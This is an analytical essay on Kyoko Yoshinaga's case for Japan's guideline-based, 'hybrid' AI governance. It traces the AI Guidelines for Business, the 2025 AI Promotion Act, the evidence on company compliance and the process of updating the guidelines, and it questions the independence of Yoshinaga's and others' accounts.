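# Kyoko Yoshinaga on Japan's soft-law approach to AI governance

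## Yoshinaga's role and the rules she describes

Kyoko Yoshinaga is a technology law scholar at Keio University in Japan who writes about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. She argues that Japan should govern AI in general through non-binding guidelines and pass binding law only for the fields that need it. In *Perspectives on the EU AI Act and Emerging Technology Regulation* (2024), an essay for Keio's magazine *Mita Hyoron*, she proposed starting with guidelines and then legislating "in individual fields as necessary". In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025), a commentary for the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), an American policy institute, she described this combination as already in place. Japan enacted a general statute on AI between the two publications.

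### An insider's account

According to Georgetown Law's *Kyoko Yoshinaga*, Yoshinaga worked from 2003 to 2023 at Mitsubishi Research Institute, a Japanese think tank, where she helped ministries develop policy and rules on information technology and cybersecurity. Towards the end she also handled compliance and risk management in the institute's AI development division. She is now a project associate professor at Keio and a fellow at Georgetown's technology law institute in Washington. Since January 2023 she has also been an expert at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an international body that works to put agreed AI principles into practice.

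Yoshinaga wrote the book *Responsible AI and Rules* (2024) with the lawyer Naohiro Furukawa. Her Keio University researcher page, *吉永 京子*, also lists a chapter on hiring algorithms in Japan and the United States, and a paper arguing that human control should be the main concern in governing highly autonomous AI.

Two of Yoshinaga's posts are directly relevant to how to read her work. The first is her seat on the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) expert committee for the AI Guidelines for Business, Japan's main non-binding guidance for companies that develop, provide or use AI. MIC's *AI事業者ガイドライン検討会 委員名簿*, the member list from the drafting of the first version, names a chair and seventeen members, including Yoshinaga, practising lawyers, and people from IBM Japan, the AI company Preferred Networks and two consumer organisations. Her co-author Furukawa sat on the committee's working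 group. IPA's later list, *第9回 AI事業者ガイドライン検討会 委員名簿* (2026), shows that Yoshinaga was still a member at the ninth meeting in March 2026.

She also advises several companies on AI ethics as an outside expert, including the telecommunications group SoftBank. SoftBank's *AI Ethics and Governance* describes the company's ethics committee as an advisory board of internal and external experts, and says that the AI Guidelines for Business feature SoftBank's initiatives.

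She therefore knows things that an outside academic would struggle to find out, such as what officials wanted from the guidelines and how company lawyers received them. But when she writes that the guidelines work, she is judging a text that she helped write and that presents a company she advises as an example. The 2024 essay mentions her committee seat, but the 2025 commentary, which describes the committee's membership as a strength of the system, does not. Her statements about how Japanese companies behave are best treated as a participant's informed account, which needs support from people with less at stake.

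### The basic terms

The law firm Baker McKenzie defines soft law as non-binding guidelines, principles or frameworks that influence behaviour without the force of legislation. Companies follow them voluntarily, or because their reputation is at risk. The firm defines hard law as statutes and regulations that carry legal penalties. Most rules fit clearly into one category, but Japan now has a statute that does not, because it creates a duty without attaching a penalty.

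Agile governance is the idea that rules for a fast-moving technology should go through repeated cycles of setting goals, acting on them, checking the results, and revising the rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, the premise is that rigid rules fixed in advance soon become obsolete and may hold back innovation. Soft law suits this approach because a ministry can update a guideline without going back to parliament.

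Rules also differ in how much detail they contain. In the English text of the AI Guidelines for Business, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and METI contrast "rule-based" regulation, which lays down detailed obligations, with a "goal-based" approach. For example, if a bank uses AI to score loan applicants, a rule-based regulation would prescribe the test for unfair bias, whereas under a goal-based guideline, the bank would be expected to watch for bias but could choose its own method.

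### From eight principles to one set of guidelines

Japan's rules for AI began as a diplomatic proposal. In April 2016, when Japan chaired the G7, its communications minister, Sanae Takaichi (prime minister by the time of Yoshinaga's 2025 commentary), met her counterparts in Takamatsu. Japan distributed a one-page sheet from the communications ministry (MIC), *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, with eight principles for people who research and develop networked AI: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Tsuchiya (2018), an MIC official, described the proposal in the presentation *Towards AI Network Society* as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework" to which the other countries agreed. The Japan Times (2016) had reported a slightly weaker outcome, that Takaichi won general support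 for further discussion.

It is harder to settle how far the proposal shaped what other countries did later. Yoshinaga credits it with setting off the international discussions that led to the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In an annex to their 2017 declaration, which Tsuchiya reproduces, the G7 ministers wrote of building on the debate "initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu". This establishes that the 2016 meeting opened the discussion in the G7, but not how much of the OECD's text came from Japan.

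On 28 July 2017, MIC's advisory group of experts published draft guidelines for AI research and development that expanded on the eight principles. MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) describes the draft as containing nine principles. The new one was collaboration, meaning that developers should pay attention to whether AI systems can connect and work with one another. The draft already contained much of the approach that Yoshinaga now defends. According to Tsuchiya's summary, the drafters wanted countries to share the guidelines as "non-binding soft law", to spare developers excessive burdens, and to review the text constantly.

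The wording also became softer between the two documents, which Yoshinaga does not discuss. In the 2016 sheet, MIC defined the principle of controllability as "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". In the 2017 draft, developers "should pay attention to" controllability. The wording for transparency and security changed in the same way. A company can meet the 2017 wording by showing that it considered the principle.

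Two documents for different readers followed in 2019. In March, a council under the Cabinet Office issued the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which rest on three values: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. The seven principles apply to society at large and especially to "state legislative and administrative bodies". They cover education, fair competition, privacy and security, and the first rules out uses of AI that infringe fundamental human rights. The council left developers and businesses to draw up their own principles. It wanted governance measures "not only in terms of the law", with industry taking the initiative through technical means.

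Businesses needed more practical guidance, which MIC's expert group provided in August 2019 with the AI Utilization Guidelines. MIC's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) sets out ten principles, this time for those who provide or use AI services and those who supply data for them. The list now includes data quality and fairness as separate principles and drops controllability, though human intervention is still a point under "proper utilization". In one of the group's model cases, a system judges from images whether a person might be about to commit a crime. The builders should avoid collecting data that singles out residents of particular regions, record where the data came from, and consider whether a human should step in before anyone acts on the judgment.

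METI took up the subject later, from the perspective of industry. Its report on the design of AI governance (METI, 2021) separated general rules for all AI from rules for specific targets, and divided the general rules into non-binding guidelines and binding regulation. Yoshinaga's thesis fits this scheme, with guidelines at the general level and binding law at the specific level. She cites the report in support, so her position is not independent of the ministry's. METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2022) followed on 28 January 2022 (an endnote in the NBR commentary mistakenly gives July). The document gave companies action goals and hypothetical examples of how to put the Social Principles into practice.

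*Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 white paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, treats the 2022 guidelines as the point when Japan confirmed its soft-law approach. The paper broadly agrees with Yoshinaga's history but is not quite independent confirmation, because its author, Tagui Ichikawa, sat on the same METI committee. Ichikawa also writes that Japan's national AI strategies gave ethics and governance much less space than comparable strategies elsewhere, and attributes this to little public interest.

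ChatGPT's release in late 2022 changed that. In May 2023 a new AI Strategy Council published a provisional list of issues. The council called for "guardrails" against risk alongside the promotion of AI, according to *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について* by the METI official Iino (飯野, 2024). In June, according to CSIS, it told MIC and METI to merge their existing guidelines and update them for generative AI. The two ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024. These replaced MIC's guidelines of 2017 and 2019 and METI's of 2022, and kept the Social Principles as their foundation. Yoshinaga, drawing on her years of work for government agencies, called it very rare for several ministries to issue guidelines together. The ministries have since revised the text more than once.

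### The AI Promotion Act

In May 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a general law on developing and using AI, usually called the AI Promotion Act in English. Most of it took effect on 4 June. The chapters on the national plan and the new headquarters took effect on 1 September, which Yoshinaga gives as the effective date of the whole Act.

The 28 articles of the *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), in the government's English version on Japanese Law Translation, deal mainly with the government itself. The national government must support research, share computing facilities and data, train people, write guidelines in line with international norms, and study cases in which AI harms people's rights. The Cabinet must adopt an AI Basic Plan, drafted by a headquarters that includes every minister and is chaired by the prime minister. Local governments,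 research institutes, businesses and citizens have the remaining responsibilities.

The important provision for companies is Article 7, which covers anyone who develops or provides AI-based products or services, or who uses AI in business. These companies "are to endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries by actively using AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. In *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japan's AI law, the law firm One Asia Lawyers regards this as in substance the only article addressed to companies, and notes that the Act contains no penalties.

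Commentators differ on how strong the duty to cooperate is, but the official texts give businesses a legal duty that is stronger than that of other private parties. In Japanese Law Translation's version of the Act, research institutes and citizens are to endeavour to cooperate, while businesses must. Its *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, a one-page government summary in English and Japanese, uses the stronger verb for businesses in both languages. The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank on data policy, describes the duty as one to "endeavor to cooperate", a familiar non-binding formula in Japanese legislation, but it worked from a machine translation. The Act states no consequence for businesses that ignore the duty and gives little indication of what cooperation would consist of.

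Commentators differ on how far the Act departs from Japan's soft-law approach. The Future of Privacy Forum sees it as a significant move away from guidelines towards a formal legislative framework. CSIS regards it as a continuation of existing policy and a "basic law", one that sets policy direction and assigns tasks. For companies, the CSIS reading seems closer to the text, since no article bans a use of AI, requires a licence or test, or sorts systems by risk. The government still influences companies' behaviour mainly through guidelines, which now have a basis in statute. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) finds no binding obligations or penalties in the guidelines issued under the Act.

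Yoshinaga similarly expects the Act to operate alongside the AI Guidelines for Business, and the two to set norms together that companies are encouraged to follow. Her account is accurate if "soft" describes how the rules work on companies, but less accurate if it means that no legal duty exists, because Article 7 creates one.

### From "soft law" to "hybrid"

The substance of her position changed little between the two texts, but the emphasis shifted. In 2024 she already wrote that Japan was amending existing laws field by field, and named the laws on financial instruments and digital platforms as examples. The essay, written for Japanese readers just as the EU's AI Act became law, mostly explains why Japan need not copy it, and presents hard law as secondary, to be added when a field requires it. She also writes that neither hard nor soft law is necessarily better and that they differ little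 in practice.

The commentary, written for an international policy audience, mentions binding law in its title. Yoshinaga complains that people have sometimes misunderstood the Japanese framework as "hands-off", though she doesn't name anyone who holds that view. She responds with a longer list of sector laws, which now includes copyright, personal data and road traffic, and calls the combination "hybrid". How well that word fits depends on what the sector laws require of companies that use AI, since the general statute requires so little.

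In her 2024 essay, Yoshinaga warned that if Japan suddenly regulated AI comprehensively by law, "no one would want to develop AI". A year later, she welcomed the new Act, even though it covers AI in general. The two positions are consistent if she objected only to a general law with detailed obligations and fines, like the EU's.

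## Why Japan chose guidelines and why companies follow them

Yoshinaga's case against a detailed general law draws partly on the government's reasoning and partly on her own view of Japanese companies.

### The reasons for soft law

Yoshinaga takes the government's reasons from the preface to the AI Guidelines for Business. Japan has a low birthrate and an ageing population, and officials see AI as an answer to the resulting labour shortages. The technology changes faster than legislators can write a law and bring it into force. Detailed rules could also stifle innovation. METI had already recommended in its 2021 report that Japan rely mainly on soft law "at least for the time being", which left the ministry room to change course.

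The labour argument explains why the government wants companies to use AI. It favours guidelines only if binding rules would slow companies down, so it depends on the argument about innovation. KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (2026), a summary of a review by Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo, independently supports the labour argument. Wang and Yokoyama describe labour shortages in agriculture, nursing, construction, retail and logistics, and ageing industrial IT systems whose engineers are close to retirement. Yokoyama considers AI "going unused" the urgent problem. The argument about speed is strongest against laws that contain technical detail. A short statute with general duties would go out of date more slowly, and ministries could update the details by regulation.

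Yoshinaga adds that existing Japanese law can handle many AI risks. She points particularly to the personal information law, which Japan has amended to stay close to the EU's data protection rules. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025), Hiroki Habuka similarly argues that AI mostly amplifies existing risks, so it is reasonable to rely on the laws that already cover them.

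Her other reason is that Japanese companies, especially listed ones, tend to avoid even slight risks. She therefore warns that a sudden comprehensive law would deter developers and make Japan less competitive. A company survey that MIC published in 2026 offers some evidence of this caution. In it, 68.9% of Japanese respondents said that their company had a policy of using generative AI, either actively or in limited areas, up from 49.7% a year earlier but still below the United States (82.8%), Germany (82.2%) and China (95.4%). Japan has no comprehensive AI law, so something else must be holding its companies back, and German companies reported more use even as the EU was phasing in its AI Act. But the survey doesn't directly test Yoshinaga's prediction about developers, because it covered the use of AI.

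The most useful evidence about developers is a working paper by Ogawa (2024), *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望* (on what Japanese businesses and citizens think about regulating AI). Ogawa, a legal scholar and visiting researcher at the University of Tokyo, interviewed people at 13 companies for an hour each in January and February 2023, more than a year before the AI Guidelines for Business came out. Nine of the companies belonged to a committee of an electronics industry association, three were medical start-ups, and the last was NEC, which also supported the study.

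Like Yoshinaga, six companies worried that strong legal regulation could hold back innovation. But seven favoured regulation in proportion to risk, and Ogawa concluded that companies could accept this even in binding law where necessary. Two said, much as Yoshinaga does, that Japanese companies innovate less because they worry about reputation and product safety. Ogawa reads this as a sign that a lack of regulation can also hold back innovation. Four companies said that third-party certification would reduce the risk to their reputation and make projects easier to approve internally. A cautious company might therefore welcome a clear legal standard.

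Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and companies have expressed different views in public. When the ministries consulted on the draft guidelines, industry groups and companies including Google and SoftBank supported the soft-law approach. Ogawa suggests the interviewees may have been franker because they spoke anonymously and for themselves. A company that publicly welcomes some regulation may end up with more than it wanted.

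### Her comparisons with other countries

Yoshinaga thinks the right instrument for governing AI depends on a country's economy, culture, existing laws and corporate habits. Her comparisons, which date from August 2024, are therefore meant to show which of these factors differ between countries.

The EU had just enacted its AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, requires high-risk systems to pass an assessment before providers sell them, and carries heavy fines. Yoshinaga notes that the EU also wanted to unify the markets of its 27 member states, a reason for legislation that Japan does not have. Japanese companies that offer AI services in the EU still have to comply with the Act.

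President Biden's October 2023 executive order instructed federal agencies but required nothing specific of companies, so Yoshinaga warns readers not to mistake it for an American turn to hard law. She checked this reading with officials and researchers in Washington in June 2024. The United States also has no comprehensive federal law on personal data, so in her view Japan's guidelines rest on a firmer legal base. She adds that New York City passed a binding law on AI in hiring, but that it reportedly does not work very well.

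The UK's sector-by-sector approach, centred on self-regulation, was closest to Japan's. Singapore also relied mainly on soft law, but gave companies a toolkit, AI Verify, for checking their systems and governance. Ziosi, Roberts and Guedes draw the same contrast in *A Comparative Framework for AI Regulatory Policy* (2024), writing that Singapore helps companies comply, while Japan "largely relies on a historical net of trust" between government and business. Yoshinaga advised them on Japan, so their agreement adds little independent support.

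President Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The AI Act remains law, but according to Habuka, the European Commission has promised simpler and lighter regulation amid concern that the EU had gone too far. Both changes make Japan's position look less unusual than it did in 2024, though they don't show that Japanese companies follow guidelines.

### How an unenforced guideline changes behaviour

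Yoshinaga believes that most Japanese companies will seriously try to follow a guideline the government issues. She often hears from people abroad that Japan is lucky, because in their countries "if it's not legally binding, no one follows it". According to KeAi Publishing's summary, Wang and Yokoyama similarly explain that Japanese agencies have long steered companies through non-binding recommendations, known as administrative guidance, and that companies care about compliance and reputation. Yoshinaga describes four pressures in more detail.

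Yoshinaga puts the most weight on reputation. She writes that companies fear damage to it "far more than legal penalties" and often treat AI ethics as part of their social responsibility. For example, she says, when the press reports a leak of personal data, the company's reputation drops immediately, so companies are nervous about complying with the Personal Information Protection Act.

That Act is a binding statute, however, so the example shows only that reputation can strengthen a legal duty, not that it can replace one. Leaks are also unusually easy to notice. By contrast, if a bank skips the check for unfair bias in its loan-scoring system, the rejected applicants will probably never find out, so the bank has little reason to fear a scandal.

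Companies also risk losing government support. Yoshinaga gives no case of a company that lost it, but she describes how the government can apply pressure through procurement. In May 2025 Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI. It applies the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business throughout procurement and contracting, so a supplier that wants government work has a commercial reason to follow those principles.

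The law firm Baker McKenzie gives a stricter example from agriculture. When farmers or cooperatives use government subsidies to adopt smart farming equipment, their service contracts must comply with the agriculture ministry's guidelines on AI and data. The firm asks whether such rules would be better called "semi-hard law". They are less voluntary than the term "soft law" suggests, since a company that ignores them may lose business. But this applies only to companies that sell to the government or to subsidised customers.

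Private parties can also give guidelines force. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* (2024) notes that, for voluntary codes in general, companies may refer to them in contracts and courts may consider them when deciding who is liable for harm. In MIC's 2025 survey of companies, discussed below, one respondent reported using the AI Guidelines for Business when reviewing contracts.

Companies also have a reason to comply if they believe that stricter law would follow if they didn't. They have some reason to doubt this. According to Habuka, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in February 2024 and the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team in May both recommended new regulation of large foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. By February 2025, a Cabinet Office study group had rejected regulating only these models and preferred existing laws and voluntary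 measures. Habuka attributes the change to the complexity of AI risks, the difficulty of assessing advanced models, deregulation in the United States, and the ruling party's loss of its majority in October 2024.

The AI Promotion Act then passed without penalties. In 2026, the government again chose non-binding rules when it drafted guidance on how AI companies disclose their training data, as Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* reports. Binding rules remain a threat, though. One Asia Lawyers notes that the second AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted in July 2026, promises continuous review of the system, including the Act.

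Even a credible threat of legislation may not influence every company. A stricter law would apply to the whole industry, so a company that ignores the guidelines keeps all the savings but bears only part of the cost if the law passes. A large company might expect its own conduct to affect the government's decision, but a small one has little reason to.

Finally, Yoshinaga argues that companies with members on government committees feel pressure to comply because they become "implicitly committed" to the guidelines they helped write. This is plausible but applies to few companies. She also says that many technology companies were already following the three earlier guidelines. If the drafters partly wrote down what these companies already did, the companies' compliance is weak evidence of how much the new text changed their behaviour.

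Several of these pressures take effect mainly after something has gone wrong. This may be why Wang and Yokoyama warn that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare but severe events.

### How much the binding form matters

Yoshinaga says that hard and soft law differ little in practice because governments increasingly ask for the same things. They all endorse principles such as safety, fairness, transparency and accountability, and international technical standards are developing alongside them. Read this way, her claim is compatible with her warning that a sudden comprehensive law would deter developers, because a cautious company would worry about fines even if the country imposing them shared its principles with countries that don't.

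The warning is harder to reconcile with her 2025 claim that companies fear reputational harm far more than legal penalties. If that is true, and companies already follow the guidelines, adding penalties should change little. Yoshinaga could reply that breaking a law causes a worse scandal than ignoring a guideline, or that a sudden law would bring uncertainty and paperwork as well as fines. Both replies are reasonable, but they imply that whether a rule is legally binding matters a good deal in practice.

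A more modest version of Yoshinaga's position avoids the problem by claiming only that guidelines may influence Japanese companies enough to be useful, while leaving them more freedom than a statute would to decide which risks to take. This version drops the idea that hard and soft law are nearly equivalent and makes the case for guidelines depend on how much companies do in response.

### What companies report doing

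The most direct evidence is a web survey that MIC ran from 15 October to 7 November 2025. It drew 120 responses from 112 member companies of five industry associations. Most respondents worked in departments that use AI (66) or provide AI services (38), and only 10 worked in departments that develop it.

| Response about the AI Guidelines for Business | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| The respondent's department knows of them | 81% |
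| The company shares or uses them company-wide | 35% |
| The department has used them in its AI governance work | 46% |

Companies that had used the guidelines did so most often to write or update internal rules, to share them as a reference, or to identify their main risks. One respondent reviews its internal checklist whenever the ministries revise the guidelines.

The figures still fall short of Yoshinaga's claim that most companies will seriously try to follow government guidelines. The associations include one for deep learning and another for AI governance, so their members probably know the guidelines better than the average Japanese company. Even so, fewer than half of the respondents had used them. Using a guideline also doesn't guarantee compliance, since a company could base its AI policy on the text and then ignore the policy. MIC reported an increase in use since 2024, but some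 of it may come from a change in the sample. The earlier survey had only 80 responses from three associations, which did not include the AI governance association.

The survey also asked respondents to choose up to five aspects of governance they considered especially important. Respondents chose security 67 times, avoiding false information 59 times, and privacy 48 times. They chose bias in AI models 11 times and explaining how the company follows the guidelines 6 times. The pattern suggests that companies concentrate on failures that would hurt them commercially or legally, although a low ranking does not prove neglect. It is less clear that guidelines without enforcement work on subjects such as bias, where companies have fewer other reasons to act.

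In a March 2026 summary of comments from companies and expert committee members, MIC listed weak motivation among the obstacles to wider use of the guidelines, along with their length, poor searchability and unclear content. One commenter noted that nothing forces companies to comply and suggested that those that do should receive some benefit. MIC proposed measures such as an award for best practice. Its search for new incentives suggests that government pressure and companies' fear for their reputation may not be enough.

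Ogawa's study indicates that many citizens also doubt that companies will comply voluntarily. Ogawa surveyed 1,000 people aged 20 to 69, matched to the census by sex, age and region, about AI in hiring, cancer diagnosis, lending and criminal sentencing. One reason for regulation, given in around 40% of responses, was that companies would not comply otherwise. About 40% wanted the state to secure requirements such as accuracy and human involvement through national guidelines, while 20% to 30% chose a law with sanctions. Fewer than 10% thought companies' own policies would be enough. The public seems to share Yoshinaga's preference for guidelines more than her confidence in companies.

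The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort that Japan launched in 2023, offers further evidence. It produced a non-binding code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and since February 2025 organisations have been able to publish reports through the OECD on how they manage AI risks. MIC's *Reporting Framework* counts 19 companies in the first round, in April 2025, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* counts a worldwide total of 25 organisations by 4 May 2026.

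Japanese companies have been prominent in the scheme. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* (2025) names Fujitsu, NEC and NTT among the major firms at the launch, and ITEdgeNews' *OECD launches global framework to monitor application of G7 Hiroshima AI code* (2025) adds Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. This shows that large Japanese companies will join a voluntary scheme, but not that they follow the code, because they write the reports themselves. The OECD states that taking part does not amount to compliance with other frameworks. Five of the six, counting NTT through its group company NTT Data, also have people on MIC's expert panels for the AI Guidelines for Business. This fits Yoshinaga's point about the commitment of companies that help with the drafting, though such companies might well have joined both anyway.

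## How the guidelines are updated and where binding law applies

Guidelines must be revised repeatedly to keep pace with technology. MIC and METI have updated the AI Guidelines for Business three times since April 2024, following a method they call agile governance.

### The agile governance cycle

MIC and METI explain the method in *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), the latest version. They ask companies to repeat its cycle of several steps because a society built on connected digital and physical systems keeps changing.

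A company first analyses an AI system's benefits and risks and how society is likely to receive it, then decides whether to go ahead. If it does, it sets goals, designs a management system to meet them, and runs that system while explaining its progress to outsiders. It monitors the results, makes improvements, and repeats the analysis when outside conditions change. For example, a bank that scores loan applicants with AI might set a limit on unexplained differences in approval rates, test for them regularly, and revisit the limit when the law changes.

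The ministries call the guidelines a "living document" and plan to update even the definitions. In July 2025, METI described the pace as about one or two new versions a year, with no fixed interval.

Companies may not yet understand agile governance. According to METI's minutes of a February 2026 committee meeting, one member said it was still poorly understood, and that people needed to stop believing they must have perfect rules on risk from the start.

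### How a new version appears

Version 1.2 took about five and a half months to prepare. MIC gathered opinions from 15 to 31 October 2025, and the company survey began at the same time. On 2 December, one of MIC's two expert panels discussed a list of topics that officials had drawn from the opinions. METI's committee, on which Yoshinaga sits, commented on drafts in February and on 5 March. MIC's panels met jointly on 12 March, and the ministries published the new version on 31 March.

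According to the ministries' slides on the update, MIC's panels raised AI agents, physical AI and the description of risks. METI's committee wanted clearer boundaries between developers, providers and users, and clearer definitions of words such as "training". Both asked for a text that was easier to use.

Other parts of government take part mainly as observers at these meetings. Observers at METI's committee include the competition authority, the data protection commission, the financial regulator and the copyright division of the Agency for Cultural Affairs. The health, agriculture and defence ministries also attended MIC's joint meeting, as MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026) records. Officials can therefore point out where a draft conflicts with the laws they administer.

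The public had a clearer role at the beginning. Before publishing version 1.0, the ministries took public comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024, according to their overview of that version. Their slides on version 1.2 list the panels, the company survey and research on governance trends as sources, but don't mention a public consultation. METI did open the March committee meeting to the public online and listed the full drafts among the meeting papers, according to METI's agenda, *AI事業者ガイドライン検討会 第9回 議事次第* (2026).

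### From version 1.0 to version 1.2

Yoshinaga notes that the ministries updated the guidelines after version 1.0, in November 2024 and March 2025. They numbered the November text 1.01, which suggests a minor revision. MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.1版）* (2025) followed on 28 March. By then the appendix covered systems that combine text, images and sound, and briefly mentioned AI agents as an emerging technology.

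Version 1.2 discusses AI agents at much greater length and defines an agent as a system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". Physical AI, such as warehouse robots and self-driving cars, takes in information through sensors, works out how to achieve an objective that people have given it, and acts without human intervention.

Most of the new advice is in MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 別添（付属資料）* (2026), the Japanese appendix on how to put the principles into practice. It warns that an AI agent might order goods or delete files when nobody intended it to, and that systems with more outside connections give attackers more ways in. The ministries' slides list the main additions for each type of company.

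| Company's role | What the ministries newly ask for |
|---|---|
| Developer | Keep the data a system handles to a minimum; check that nobody has maliciously altered a model; recognise that a language model's stated reasons don't reveal how it reached a decision |
| Provider | Build in points for human judgment; restrict the tools and permissions an agent has; delete personal data left in the hardware of physical AI |
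| Business user | Check records of what the system did; use human judgment where an output could cause serious harm; keep enough expertise to maintain code that AI has written |

The appendix's new examples include an airline's agent that suggests a destination, checks for seats and books the flight through outside systems. Under the new advice, the airline should let the agent reach only the systems it needs, give it no more permissions than booking requires, and arrange for a person to intervene. A user company that runs an agent in its sales department should check the agent's records regularly.

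The ministries state in the guidelines' appendix that companies don't have to carry out everything in it, and they expect each company to decide which measures its own risks justify. The guidelines would not prevent a company from deciding that an agent with access to customer records needs no extra safeguards.

The advice on human judgment is also not fully settled. At the March meeting, according to METI's minutes, a member warned that companies might think they had dealt with a risk just by putting a person in the process. In some cases this doesn't reduce the risk, and in others it defeats the purpose of using AI. The member wanted the committee to use the following year to work out when human involvement is necessary. In a footnote to the appendix, the ministries accept that people may be unable to keep up with fast interactions between AI systems, and suggest studying ways for the systems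 to monitor one another.

The committee put off other subjects too. Version 1.2 only briefly mentions "agentic AI", in which several agents work together, partly because members wanted to wait for the OECD's definitions. One member said in March that code-generating AI had attracted the most attention over the previous months and deserved its own section, but left this for the next year. Annual revision is quick compared with legislation but slow for a technology that companies can adopt within weeks, and companies had started using agents before the guidance on them arrived.

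### The December 2025 guidelines

The AI Promotion Act added another layer of soft law. On 19 December 2025, the prime minister's Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters adopted its *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) under Article 13 of the Act. The Cabinet Office had invited public comments on the draft for only a week, closing the comment period eight days before the decision.

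The December guidelines cover more people than the AI Guidelines for Business, but in less detail. They address national and local government, research institutes, businesses and citizens, whereas the AI Guidelines for Business address only those who develop, provide or use AI in their work. Clifford Chance explains that under the December guidelines, businesses, including foreign companies that offer AI services in Japan, should manage risks throughout a system's life, explain where training data came from, plan for disruptions and consider intellectual property holders. The December guidelines also adopt agile governance as a principle.

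The December guidelines set out general expectations for companies, and the AI Guidelines for Business give practical methods. The legal connection between them is loose. According to the March minutes, the December text directs businesses to use international norms, standards and "various guidelines", without naming the AI Guidelines for Business. One member argued that this gave the AI Guidelines for Business a kind of indirect legal backing, though without compulsion. Others had wanted the new version to say that following the guidelines was beginning to have a basis in law. The ministries chose more cautious wording. The preface to version 1.2 mentions the Act, and a footnote describes the December guidelines as encouraging voluntary efforts.

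Even so, Clifford Chance expects that if an AI-related incident leads to a dispute, having followed the December guidelines would help directors show that they had fulfilled their duties. It also points out that the Act lets the government take "other necessary measures" against improper uses of AI without clearly defining them, which gives companies another reason to be careful.

### Whether broad membership makes the rules legitimate

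Yoshinaga argues that the committee's mix of academics, lawyers, technology firms, start-ups and civil-society groups brings in different perspectives, which makes the guidelines more legitimate and builds support for them. METI gives much the same reason for involving outsiders in the drafting.

According to IPA's list for March 2026, the committee had a chair, who was a university vice-president, and fifteen other members. Six came from companies, three were academics (including Yoshinaga), three were lawyers, two came from consumer organisations, and one was a standards specialist from a public research institute. The secretariat, which prepares the drafts, consisted of METI, Japan's AI Safety Institute and the consulting firm PwC.

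The obvious objection is that companies are helping to write their own rules and would prefer lenient ones. Their representatives outnumber those of consumers three to one on the committee, though they don't have a majority. No member comes from a trade union, although people may lose their jobs to AI.

The discussions in 2026 don't show that companies control the result. In March one member asked the ministries to leave out unemployment and the concentration of data and profits, because a single company can't solve these problems. The published appendix still covers risks that need a response from society as a whole, with a note that companies don't have to tackle every risk at once. Other members asked for stricter advice on agents, and the ministries adopted some of it, including limits on permissions. But the minutes don't name the speakers, so outsiders can't tell whether company members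 asked for the softer wording.

Companies can also gain publicity from the guidelines. For version 1.2, the ministries added case studies of AI governance at IBM and Amazon Web Services, and updated those of NEC, Toshiba, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT Data. IBM's Japanese subsidiary and Fujitsu have people on the committee.

Yoshinaga doesn't answer the objection directly. Apart from her point that companies on a committee feel committed to its rules, her closest reply is in her 2024 essay, where she writes that AI developers sometimes don't know the limits set by data protection and copyright law, while legal scholars tend to focus on regulation without knowing the technology well. These gaps in knowledge are a good reason for officials to consult companies, but a weaker reason to give them seats on the committee, since they could also submit evidence from outside. Her argument would be stronger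 if the minutes named the speakers and more members represented the people AI systems affect.

### Binding law in five fields

The other part of Yoshinaga's "hybrid" is binding law for particular sectors. In her 2025 commentary, she gives five examples and concludes that targeted hard laws ensure "safety and accountability". Two of the five clearly impose duties on companies.

One binding law covers digital platforms and requires providers to ensure fairness in the digital market. Yoshinaga acknowledges that it doesn't target AI directly, but she includes it because platforms use AI to choose and recommend much of what they display, so a duty to be open about these choices also makes the algorithms more transparent. This helps a shop that wants to know why its products have dropped in a platform's rankings, but not someone who was refused a loan by a bank's AI.

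The Financial Instruments and Exchange Act provides the clearest safeguard. It requires firms that use algorithms to trade at high speed to register and manage their risks, so a regulator knows who they are before anything goes wrong, which no voluntary guideline can guarantee. But the duty applies because of the speed and method of trading, whether or not the algorithm uses AI, and it covers a small part of finance.

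Copyright reverses the arrangement Yoshinaga describes, because hard law gives developers more freedom while guidelines supply some of the safeguards. By her own account, Japan amended the Copyright Act to make it easier to develop and train AI models. If anything, the amendment leaves authors with less control over their work. Much of the new protection for authors is in soft law. The December guidelines recommend that companies consider rights holders and explain their training data, and the government's newer guidance on disclosing such data is also non-binding.

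The Act on the Protection of Personal Information imposes binding duties, which supports Yoshinaga's claim about safeguards. But the amendments she lists in 2025 made it easier to develop and train AI, so they support a claim about promoting innovation instead.

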